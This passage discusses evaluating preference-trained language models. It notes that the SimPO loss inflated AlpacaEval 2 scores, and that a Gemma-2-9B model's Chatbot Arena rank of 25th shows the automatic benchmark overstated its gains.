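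*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) studies how to choose response pairs. Training with the SimPO loss on randomly selected pairs raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 50 points, and training on the original UltraFeedback pairs raised it by 57. A different loss gained only 7 points from the same UltraFeedback pairs. SimPO also slightly lowered the score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check. A high AlpacaEval 2 score may therefore result more from the loss than from the quality of the ranking.

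Votes from people who don't know which model they are rating are better evidence. Meng and colleagues developed their Gemma-2-9B model using only automatic measures, then submitted it to Chatbot Arena, which collects such votes. It ranked 25th, compared with 36th for the original Gemma, and first among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, so human users also saw an improvement.

The same model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 72.4%, compared with 55.0% for GPT-4 Turbo and 40.5% for Claude 3 Opus. Those margins would suggest a place near the top of the human ranking, but the model ranked 25th. The automatic benchmark correctly showed the direction of the change but greatly overstated its size.
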